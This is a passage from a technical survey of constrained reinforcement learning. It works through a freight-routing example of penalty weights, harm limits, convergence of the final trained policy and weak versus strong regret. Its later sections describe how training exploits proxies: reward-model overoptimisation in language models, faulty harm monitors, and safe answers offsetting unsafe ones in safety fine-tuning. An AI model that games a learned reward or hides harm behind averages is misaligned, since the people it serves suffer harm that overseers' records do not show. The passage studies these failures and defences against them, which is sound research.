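where $z'$ is the balance after the step. The function $\Phi$ is zero while the balance is zero or negative, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. The price of one more unit of harm is roughly the slope of $\Phi$ at the current balance, so it is zero at first and grows as violations accumulate, up to a maximum. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so over a whole run the system receives its original reward minus $\Phi$ of the final balance.

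Yu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the accumulated violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so with a hundred times as many steps, the bounds on the per-step averages are about ten times smaller. Their analysis covers one limit and a finite set of states, and it requires the designer to know how far below the limit some policy stays. Ten times as many steps also require about 300 times as much computation.

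A negative balance works as credit. If group 2 has had several quiet months, lorries can return to its district without penalty until the credit runs out. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' multipliers cannot fall below zero, which restricts this kind of credit.

### When no correct weight exists

The ties arise even when the designer can use any randomised policy. Without that freedom, the problem may be non-convex, and then the best permitted policy may not maximise the penalised reward at any weight. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova:

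$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. On this interval, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises as $x$ grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x = \arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is $\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

With a fixed weight $c$, the problem is to minimise $\cos x + c\sin x$. The graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. The function equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$.

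| Weight | Minimiser | $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c < 1$ | $x = \pi/2$ | 1, above the limit | 0 |
| $c = 1$ | both ends | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| $c > 1$ | $x = 0$ | 0 | 1 |

No fixed penalty weight makes $\pi/6$ the minimizer. The Lagrange multiplier for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is about 0.58, but with that weight the penalized objective is highest at $\pi/6$, making it the worst point in the interval. In the freight example, the correct weights at least make the right policy one of the optimal ones.

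Randomising removes this second failure. Choosing $x = 0$ half of the time and $x = \pi/2$ the other half gives averages of 0.5 for both $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which meets the limit on average and is better than 0.87. But the two ends have equal scores when $c = 1$, so the designer again faces the problem of ties. Paternain and colleagues' result allows any randomised policy, so it does not conflict with the cosine example.

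Many real systems cannot randomise freely. A city may refuse to let chance decide who loses sleep, and a neural network may be able to represent only some policies. Suppose the city bans randomising and opens a fourth route, D, which earns 5 and harms each group by 1. D is the best single route within the limits of 2. But using A and B on an eighth of nights each and C on the rest would do the same harm and earn 5.25. That mixture scores 0.25 more than D at any weights, so at least one of A, B and C also scores more than D, and no fixed weights will select D.

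Multipliers that are updated during training can also fail on a non-convex problem. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier updates, which has the same effect as adding $\frac{\rho}{2}(\sin x - \varepsilon)^2$ to the Lagrangian. At the correct multiplier and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, any $\rho$ above about 1.54 turns the Lagrangian's local maximum into a local minimum, where gradient descent can settle. This guarantee is only local, so gradient descent from a poor starting point may still end up elsewhere.

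### Charging only for the excess

A penalty on the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit can avoid both failures, and Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. By the exact-penalty theorem, any weight above the largest multiplier recovers the constrained solution. In the freight example, suppose the weight is 0.8 for both groups and group 2 is already at its limit. Replacing a night on C with a night on A then earns 6 more but adds a penalty of 6.4, so the permitted mixture is optimal, with a score of 6.5. With a weight of 0.7, the added penalty is only 5.6, and the best policy uses A on three quarters of nights, which raises group 2's average harm to 6, above its limit.

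But the penalty protects group 2 only when it applies to average harm, so it cannot be a reward for single nights. If the city instead applies the same weight to each night's excess, a night on A always incurs a penalty of $0.8 \times (8-2) = 4.8$. Route A then scores 5.2, B scores 3.2 and C scores 4, so the optimiser chooses A every night and group 2 is not protected.

The required weight also rises if the designer cannot randomise. When the fourth route is included, the weight must exceed 5/6 before D beats A, compared with 3/4 when mixtures are allowed. In the cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it must exceed 1.73, three times the multiplier. A large enough penalty on the excess still works in both cases, but the multiplier no longer gives the size needed.

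A limit of zero is a special case because, if harm is never negative, all harm is excess, and the plain penalty equals the penalty on the excess. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that any fixed weight above the multiplier then solves the constrained problem, provided that a finite multiplier exists. In the freight example, weights of 0.8 therefore correctly select the ring road when the limits are zero. The paper uses this result to set a minimum for its multiplier, because a long series of batches without violations would otherwise shrink the multiplier towards zero and remove the pressure to keep meeting the constraint.

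### Breaking ties with entropy

Many training methods reward a policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, or penalise its divergence from a reference policy. Either term can remove ties between optimal policies. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) shows that with an entropy term, exactly one policy maximises the Lagrangian for each set of multipliers, under an assumption about how often policies visit each state. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) finds a unique optimum when the added term is a divergence from a reference distribution.

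In the freight example, adding $\tau$ times the entropy makes the probability of each route proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$. To get probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the ring road must score $\tau\ln 2$ more than each of the others, so the weights have to be

$$w_1 = 0.5 + \frac{\tau\ln 2}{8}, \qquad w_2 = 0.75 + \frac{\tau\ln 2}{8}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the weights are about 0.587 and 0.837, and the permitted mixture is the only optimal policy. Fixed weights can therefore replace the limits here, but they differ from the old weights of 0.5 and 0.75. With the old weights, the scores are equal and the policy uses each route on a third of nights, which causes each group a harm of 2.67 and breaks both limits.

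Entropy also makes errors in the weights less serious. If group 2's weight is 0.05 too low, its harm rises from 2 to about 2.7 when $\tau = 1$, instead of jumping to 8. A small $\tau$ helps little, since the same error raises the harm to 7.6 when $\tau = 0.1$. However, a large $\tau$ can push the policy towards poor actions for the sake of variety.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for diverging from the original language model, so exact ties are less of a concern. But the reference policy must include the actions that the limits require, because the penalty gives zero probability to any action the reference never takes. If the city's reference is its present practice of using route A every night, the penalised policy can only use route A, whatever the weights.

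### When the environment changes

Even with a unique optimum, the designer has to find the correct penalty weights, which depend on everything else the policy could do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that these weights depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown at the start of reinforcement learning.

Suppose an improvement to the ring road raises its reward from 4 to 5. The limits of 2 still give the same mixture of routes, but the best multipliers fall from 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.375 and 0.625. If the city retrains with $\tau = 1$ and keeps the weights that were correct before, each group's harm drops to about 1.1 and the reward is 6.1, although the limits allow 7. If roadworks instead reduce the ring road's reward to 3, each group's harm rises to about 2.9 with the same weights.

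Someone who believes that a unit of sleep has a fixed value in freight may welcome these changes, since avoiding harm means giving up less freight in the first case and more in the second. But someone who promised residents a maximum of 2 has to search for new weights. A penalty on harm above 2 avoids the search if its weight is large enough for both situations. A weight of 0.8 would fail after the roadworks, when group 2's multiplier rises to 0.875, but a weight of 1 would still work.

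The table compares the methods. "Solves" means that the optimal policy earns the most reward the limits permit.

| Method | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty, limits of zero | Solves the constrained problem | Harm is never negative and each weight exceeds its finite multiplier |
| Plain penalty, one optimal policy | Solves the constrained problem | Zero duality gap and exactly correct multipliers |
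| Plain penalty, several optimal policies | The right policy is optimal, but so are others | Zero duality gap and exactly correct multipliers |
| Plain penalty, non-convex problem | None, and suitable weights may not exist | – |
| Penalty with entropy or divergence term | Solves the constrained problem with that term added | Correct multipliers for the new objective, unrestricted policies and a reference that includes the necessary actions |
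| Penalty on average excess | Solves the constrained problem | Weights above the multipliers if the duality gap is zero, possibly higher otherwise |
| Fixed reward with a running balance in the state | Average violation and lost reward tend to zero | One limit, finite states and known room under the limit |
| Multipliers that move after deployment | Long-run averages meet the limits, with nearly the best reward | Continued measurement of harm and a policy with room under every limit |

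## Whether the final trained policy obeys limits met on average

Multiplier training produces a new policy in every round. Most guarantees concern the average over these policies, but designers usually deploy only the last one. The table shows how much this difference can matter in the freight example. The set-up is the same as in the earlier multiplier run, except that the step size is 0.01 instead of 0.05 and training is longer.

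| Rounds so far | Last route | Shares of A, B, C so far | Average harm to groups 1 and 2 | Harm under the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B | 0.600, 0.400, 0 | (3.2, 4.8) | (8, 0) |
| 100 | A | 0.350, 0.300, 0.350 | (2.4, 2.8) | (0, 8) |
| 1,000 | A | 0.260, 0.255, 0.485 | (2.04, 2.08) | (0, 8) |
| 1,001 | C | 0.260, 0.255, 0.486 | (2.04, 2.08) | (0, 0) |
| 1,002 | B | 0.259, 0.255, 0.485 | (2.04, 2.08) | (8, 0) |

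The shares again approach 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. But from round 30 onwards, training repeats the sequence B, C, A, C, and each group suffers a harm of either 8 or 0 in every round. A city that stops training after 1,000 rounds sends every lorry past group 2, while one that stops after 1,002 sends them all past group 1.

A smaller step size would not solve this, because the three routes tie even when the multipliers are exactly at their best values, 0.5 and 0.75, and the multipliers already stay within 0.05 of those. The city could save the policy from every round and deploy the best one that meets both limits, but that policy is the ring road, which earns 4 instead of 6.5.

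### Weak and strong regret

In Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, the term for this problem is error cancellation: caution in some rounds offsets violations in others. Whether a guarantee allows it depends on how the violations are added up over $K$ rounds:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_g(\pi_k) - d_g\big), \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\, J_g(\pi_k) - d_g\big).$$

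The largest of these sums over all groups is the weak or strong regret for the constraints. Weak and strong regret for lost reward are defined similarly. Researchers try to prove that regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $K$, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

In the freight example, group 2 is 6 units over its limit in one round out of four and 2 units under it in the other three. Its weak sum is 80 after 1,000 rounds and still 80 after 10,000. Its strong sum is 1,560 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing by 6 every four rounds. Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have zero weak regret while breaking a limit in every second episode.

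Suppose each round lasts a month. Group 2 then has one month of lost sleep followed by three quiet ones, and weak regret lets the quiet months offset the bad one. This is reasonable if the city meant to limit the total over four months, but not if it meant to protect people each month. A quiet April does not restore a job someone lost through exhaustion in March, and some of the people who suffered in March may have moved away by then.

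Strong regret rules out this kind of compensation. If the average of the positive violations is 0.1, a group can be a full unit over its limit in at most a tenth of rounds. Violations can still occur early in training, and the guarantee does not identify the rounds in which they occur.

### Deploying the mixture

One remedy is to store the policies from all the rounds and draw one at random for each episode, since the guarantee covers this mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that any single policy drawn may seriously violate the limits and that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory. A thousand versions of a language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take 14 terabytes.

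The designer does not have to keep every stored policy, because a mixture needs at most one more policy than there are limits. Once the designer has estimated the reward and harms of each stored policy, a linear programme can choose which to keep. With twenty groups, the designer would still have to keep up to twenty-one models, and any one of them could break a limit when drawn.

### Regularisation

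Müller and colleagues change the training problem so that the policies themselves settle down. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, each multiplied by a small number $\tau$. One is the policy's entropy, which removes ties between routes. The other is half the sum of the squared multipliers, which changes the multiplier update to

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_g + \eta\,(J_g(\pi) - d_g)\big).$$

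Each multiplier now shrinks slightly in every round, which damps the oscillation but introduces a small bias. (Müller and colleagues also cap the multipliers.) A positive multiplier stays constant only if $J_g(\pi) - d_g = \tau\lambda_g$, so the policy that training converges to breaks every limit that has a positive multiplier. In the freight example with $\tau = 0.1$, this policy uses the three routes with probabilities of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 and causes harms of (2.05, 2.08). These are much better than 0 or 8, and the city can correct for the bias by setting slightly lower limits in training. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the bias but slows convergence.

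With this method, Müller and colleagues gave the first proof that an efficient primal-dual algorithm can achieve sublinear strong regret in an unknown environment. Their proof covers any number of limits, whereas the closest earlier analysis covered only one, so it could not handle two groups. Müller and colleagues' proof requires a finite number of states, a fixed number of steps per episode and the Slater condition. In simple simulated environments, their algorithm's strong regret grew sublinearly, while that of unregularised algorithms did not.

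### Augmented Lagrangians

Lu and colleagues' paper on augmented Lagrangians, from May 2026, adds a quadratic penalty on violations instead. In effect, the price of harm to group $g$ becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda_g + \rho\,(J_g(\pi) - d_g)\big),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The price therefore responds to the harm of the policy under consideration without waiting for the next multiplier update. After each policy step, the multiplier moves halfway to this price.

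At the best multipliers, every freight policy has an ordinary Lagrangian of 6.5. With $\rho = 0.1$, the quadratic term lowers this to 6.1 for the ring road and 4.5 for using route A every night. Only the permitted mixture still scores 6.5, which breaks the tie. Unlike regularisation, the quadratic term does not shift the solution away from the limits.

The policy step is harder because the reward now depends on the policy's own average harm, while standard methods assume a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues prove that, after a number of policy updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, the final policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted reward and exceeds no limit by more than $\varepsilon$. They assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state, which excludes systems that always start in the same state. They acknowledge that the bound depends strongly on the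 smallest starting probability.

On a small grid with a cliff, Lu and colleagues' method converged smoothly, while ordinary primal-dual training oscillated. Müller and colleagues' algorithm did not reach the best policy there, even though Lu and colleagues had searched for good settings for every method.

### Faster rates from dual descent

In October 2026 the same team published *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that needs no assumption about starting states. The paper begins with dual descent, which solves the policy problem almost exactly for the current multipliers before updating them. An entropy term again removes ties, so the designer can recover a single policy from the final multipliers.

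This works only if the policy doesn't change too abruptly when the multipliers change. The paper shows that, with $m$ limits and with rewards and harms between 0 and 1, the expected harms change by at most $m/(\tau(1-\gamma)^3)$ times the change in the multipliers, so the steps have to be small. With twenty groups, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the step size in the paper's first theorem would be five billionths.

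Solving the policy problem again for every set of multipliers takes a lot of computation. The paper proves that a single policy update per round is enough if the multipliers change slowly, because the policy can then keep up with them. Starting from an accurate solution to the first policy problem speeds up the method further.

The table compares the bounds on the number of policy updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for Müller and colleagues comes from Lu and colleagues' comparison.

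| Method | Updates for an error of $\varepsilon$ | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Slater condition, fixed number of steps |
| Augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ | 64 times | Any state can be the starting state |
| Primal-dual (October 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 32 times | Slater condition |
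| Primal-dual with an accurate first policy (October 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Slater condition |
| Dual descent (October 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4 times | Slater condition, each policy problem solved almost exactly |

These are upper bounds, so real training may be much faster. They also allow the final policy to exceed each limit by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. In the October paper's experiments on small problems with finitely many states, the new primal-dual method converged faster than five earlier methods and did not oscillate.

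### Neural-network policies

All the bounds in the table are for policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. Both 2026 papers extend their proofs to log-linear policies, which compute the probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, but not to neural networks. The features have to be extremely good, because the permitted approximation error shrinks with $\varepsilon^{16}$ in the May paper and with $\varepsilon^4$ in the October paper.

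The May paper tests neural networks on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks. The augmented Lagrangian performed about as well as CPO and PPO with ordinary multipliers. This does not show that a method with better guarantees for small problems produces safer neural networks.

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) come closer to a guarantee for language models. They first use a simple problem to show why simultaneous updates fail. One player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is (0, 0), but each update moves the pair at right angles to the line between it and the solution. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by half a per cent per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

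Optimistic updates counter this by predicting the next gradient. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, the multiplier moves by $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ times the step size, which assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again. Summed over the rounds, these updates amount to proportional-integral control with equal weight on the present violation and on the sum of past ones, except that the multiplier can't fall below zero.

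If training can choose any distribution over answers, the distance to the solution provably shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof requires the Slater condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every possible answer some minimum probability. For models with adjustable parameters, including neural networks, the last policy provably reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. This result also assumes that answer probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that each update is nearly exact.

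The size of the neighbourhood depends partly on the probability of the least likely answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. The guarantee may therefore be very loose for a real chatbot.

Li, Ju and Shroff also trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their method met the safety limit and scored better than ordinary primal-dual training on both helpfulness and safety. But they chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, so the result shows that their method tolerates bad settings better, but not that it outperforms well-tuned training. The same reward and cost models that guided training also produced the scores. The experiment also differed from the algorithm in the proof, because it used PPO for the policy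 and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier.

### Many limits at once

These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when many limits interact. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) studied a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. Each station could be active for at most 60 per cent of the time, and each user could switch stations in at most 1.5 per cent of time slots. A switch required a request from the user and acceptance by the station, so the 23 limits affected one another. They apply to energy and switching rather than harm to people, but they have the same form as per-group limits.

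Jeong and colleagues trained neural networks with two kinds of price. Lagrangian multipliers changed only between episodes. Lyapunov queues, named after a tool for analysing stability, changed in every time slot:

$$Z \leftarrow \max(0,\; Z + \text{use} - \text{allowance}).$$

A queue starts each episode at zero and grows when a user or station uses up its budget too quickly. It can therefore respond within an episode, unlike a multiplier.

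For multiplier methods, Jeong and colleagues prove that the average violation over $K$ training episodes is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$. They allow for neural networks by assuming that each policy step comes within a fixed error of the best possible step. The guarantee is weak because they average the violations before discarding negative values, so episodes that stay under the limit can offset episodes that exceed it.

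Under the default settings, queue and multiplier prices gave similar service, but queues needed 10 training episodes while most of the multiplier methods needed 70. With shorter episodes or less energy, queues did worse because their prices took too long to rise. The table shows the share of time with no active station for one pair of methods. The scaled queue multiplies the energy price by eight.

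| Setting | Multipliers | Queues | Scaled queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 10,000 slots | 7.3% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Stations active at most 50% of the time | 7.3% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Episodes of 2,000 slots | 5.4% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Neither kind of price kept individual episodes within their budgets. During the main tests, a separate rule blocked any action that would exceed a budget. When Jeong and colleagues switched this rule off, at least 96 per cent of episodes exceeded some budget under every trained method. Each individual budget may have been exceeded much less often. With 23 budgets, a 13 per cent chance of exceeding each one would be enough to produce a 96 per cent rate if violations were independent.

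The blocking rule works because each action's budget use is known in advance and the system can always switch a station off or leave a user where they are. A city could enforce a monthly allowance of lost sleep in the same way if it could predict the harm from each route and the ring road stayed open.

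## How optimisers exploit penalties and limits

A training method can solve the constrained problem exactly and still leave people worse off than the designer intended. Training searches for the highest reward available under the penalties and limits, so it can raise reward by exploiting any gap between the recorded harm and the harm people suffer.

### Harm that earns more than it costs

Under a plain penalty, the best policy accepts harm whenever the reward gained per unit of harm exceeds the penalty weight. In the freight example, weights of 0.8 keep every lorry on the ring road, because a night on route A scores $10 - 6.4 = 3.6$ and a night on the ring road scores 4. If every delivery becomes 10 per cent more valuable, A scores $11 - 6.4 = 4.6$ and the ring road 4.4. The best policy then uses A every night, and group 2's harm rises from 0 to 8 although the weights are the same. Limits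 of 2 would give the same mixture of routes before and after the change.

Achiam and colleagues' simulated robot kept leaving its safe zone when the penalty weight was 1, an experimental case of reward outweighing the penalty for harm. The claim that this harm grows with the scale of reward comes from a derivation, and the closest experiment had mixed results. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned language models on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed into the training data. They raised the harmful share from 5 to 50 per cent and measured how often the finished model gave harmful answers. The rate rose from 39.5 to 48.9 per cent with Lisa, a defence that pulls the model back towards a safer version. It stayed at about 37 per cent with AsFT, which puts a fixed penalty on changes in unsafe directions, and rose from 31.1 to 34.0 per cent with their own method,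 which uses a constraint. The experiment used supervised training and increased the pressure from bad data rather than the size of a reward.

### Using up the allowance

A harm limit places no penalty on harm below it. If the best policy without limits breaks at least one of them, the best permitted policy must harm at least one group by exactly the amount its limit allows. Otherwise, using the unrestricted policy with a small probability would raise the reward and still keep every group within its limit.

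Improvements that should help a group may therefore not reduce the harm it suffers. Suppose the city buys quieter lorries that halve the harm of route A from 8 to 4. With the limit still at 2, the best policy doubles its use of A to half of all nights and cuts its use of the ring road to a quarter. The reward rises from 6.5 to 8, but group 2 loses as much sleep as before.

A small penalty on harm below the limit would not help here, because it has no effect until it exceeds 1.5 per unit, and above that the policy stops using A altogether. Lowering group 2's limit to 1 when the new lorries arrive would give the residents the full benefit of the improvement.

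Training does not always bring costs up to the limit. In simulation, constrained policy optimisation held costs close to the limit, but the Safe RLHF model in Liu and colleagues' test finished far below its limit.

### Measurement error at a binding limit

Suppose a faulty monitor records route A's harm to group 2 as 6 instead of 8. The optimiser can now use A on a third of nights, because $6 \times 1/3 = 2$. The reward rises to 7, the recorded harm is exactly 2, and the true harm is $8 \times 1/3 = 2.67$. In general, if the monitor records a fraction $f$ of the true harm, a binding limit $d$ allows a true harm of $d/f$. If harm had been well below the limit, the same fault might have made no difference.

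Errors that cancel out on average don't cancel out after optimisation. Suppose two parallel streets cross group 2's district, each with a reward of 10 and a true harm of 8, and the monitor records a harm of 6 on the first and 10 on the second. The average record is correct, but the best policy under these records uses only the first street, and the true harm is again 2.67.

Experiments show the same thing happening with estimated harm. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that primal-dual training that reuses data from earlier policies significantly underestimated the cost and so failed to meet the constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key reason constrained training breaks its limits. It proposes storing unsafe states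 met earlier in training and adding an extra cost for policies that return to similar regions.

The usual defence is a safety margin. If the city suspects that the monitor may miss up to a quarter of the harm, it can train with a limit of 1.5 for group 2. If the monitor wrongly records 6, the policy uses A on a quarter of nights, and the true harm is 2. If the monitor is accurate, the policy uses A on only three sixteenths of nights, and the unnecessary margin reduces reward by 0.375 units.

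Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their cautious version satisfied the constraint better but could reduce reward, so they added a step that gradually reduces the uncertainty in the cost estimates. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shrinks the margin on a fixed schedule, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. This method doesn't require a known safe policy in advance, and it keeps the total violation bounded however long training runs.

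A margin covers only errors the designer expects, and confidence bounds cover only sampling error. If the city tests the finished policy with the same faulty monitor, the policy passes. Sleep diaries, collected separately and never used in training, could reveal the fault. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends evaluating chatbots with adversarial prompts, separate safety tests, and human judgements that were not used in training.

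### Pushing a learned score too far

In language models, the signals are learned, and their errors depend on what the policy does. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. As training moves the policy towards unusual answers, it can find answers that score well but that people dislike. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and training a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far lowered the gold-standard score.

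Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to counter overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a substitute for human judgement. As training raised either reward, this average first rose and then fell. They called the reward's value at that turning point a proxy point and set it as the target for that reward.

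The two versions that did best both kept the model as close as possible to its original form. The first brought each reward up to at least its proxy point, and the second held each reward exactly there. The second did slightly better at the end, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its target in the first. A third version, which maximised both rewards below their proxy points, did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, the second version also held up better than PPO with fixed weights.

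The reward targets had to be accurate. Raising them by 10 per cent made the results worse, because training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and lowering them by 10 per cent made performance level off too early. Because the two rewards were correlated, finding their targets together worked better than finding them one at a time. The method also needs independent measurements, since finding the targets required the separate quality measure. The study covered only two rewards and used no human ratings.

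Later work mostly addresses errors in the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimisation to uncertainty about rewards for unfamiliar answers, and looks for the policy that does best under an adversarially chosen reward model. This works like a safety margin, except that the pessimism applies to reward instead of harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the constrained method as a baseline, with a single reward model built on a language model.

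### Errors that differ by group

If a learned harm signal misses more of one group's harm than another's, that group suffers more than its limit permits while the records show equal treatment. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which skewed preference data make a reward model less faithful to some demographic groups. Its method, FARO, uses multipliers to enforce parity constraints on the reward model before it is used to train a policy. The simplest constraint requires the average probability that the model gives to the answer people preferred to be nearly the same for every group.

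To save computation, FARO compares each group with one reference group, so twenty groups need 19 comparisons instead of 190. However, the gap between two non-reference groups can be as large as their two tolerances combined. The guarantee also includes an error term that shrinks as the square root of the smallest group's sample size grows, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

The experiments used three small language models and questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. On questions whose text does not contain the answer, the bias score fell in all nine combinations of model and constraint. The largest fall was from 14.7 to 6.8 and the smallest from 11.4 to 10.9. Accuracy on those questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage points. The experiments compared results with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without constraints,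 so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

Choi and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the fairer reward is at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward, up to a small error. Their experiments do not test this claim, because they used the reward model only to score or rerank answers.

Parity also does not correct errors that affect both groups equally. If the city's monitor recorded 6 instead of 8 for both districts, it would treat them alike, but both would suffer a harm of 2.67.

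### Safe cases that offset harmful ones

A group's limit bounds the average harm to its members, so low harm to some can hide high harm to others. Suppose half of group 2 sleeps through the noise and the other half loses 16 units on a night when lorries use route A. The group average for such a night is still 8, so the best permitted policy still uses A on a quarter of nights. The light sleepers then lose an average of 4 units a night, twice the limit. Dividing the group into smaller subgroups would expose this, but only if someone could identify the light sleepers.

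Unlike lost sleep, the learned cost scores used for chatbots can be negative, so an average can hide more harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two prompts whose answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, yet the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. Lowering the first cost from −10 to −20 would help nobody, but it would offset two more answers with a cost of 5.

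Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(0, C)$ before averaging. The rectified costs in the example are 0 and 5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. Requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C)\big] = 0$$

is the same as requiring every answer to be safe. Because a limit of zero fails the Slater condition, RePO replaces the multiplier with a penalty weight that only ever rises, up to a cap. It trains safe answers for helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones for helpfulness minus the weighted cost.

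Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the starting model already met the limit on average but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts, training with an expected-cost limit made it no safer. By the last training steps, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The table shows results on test prompts for Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model. A cost at or below zero counts as safe.

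| Model and method | Average cost | Change in helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
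| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B is a clear case of compensation, since its average cost is far below the limit but almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models, though GPT-4o still judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe. The higher figures came from the same cost model that guided training, but GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts, so the difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of over-optimisation.

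Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost alone, but the training differed in other ways. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, and for Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that others had already trained. The direction of the result is credible, but these differences may account for some of its size.

### Limits on the tail

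Requiring every case to be safe is often too strict, but a limit on tail risk can restrict the bad cases without ruling them out. Tail risk can be measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 10 per cent. Under the freight policy that earns 6.5, group 2 suffers a harm of 8 on a quarter of nights, so its CVaR at 10 per cent is 8. To bring that down to 2, the city can use route A on only one night in forty. If the same limit applies to group 1, the reward falls to 4.25, barely more than the ring road earns.

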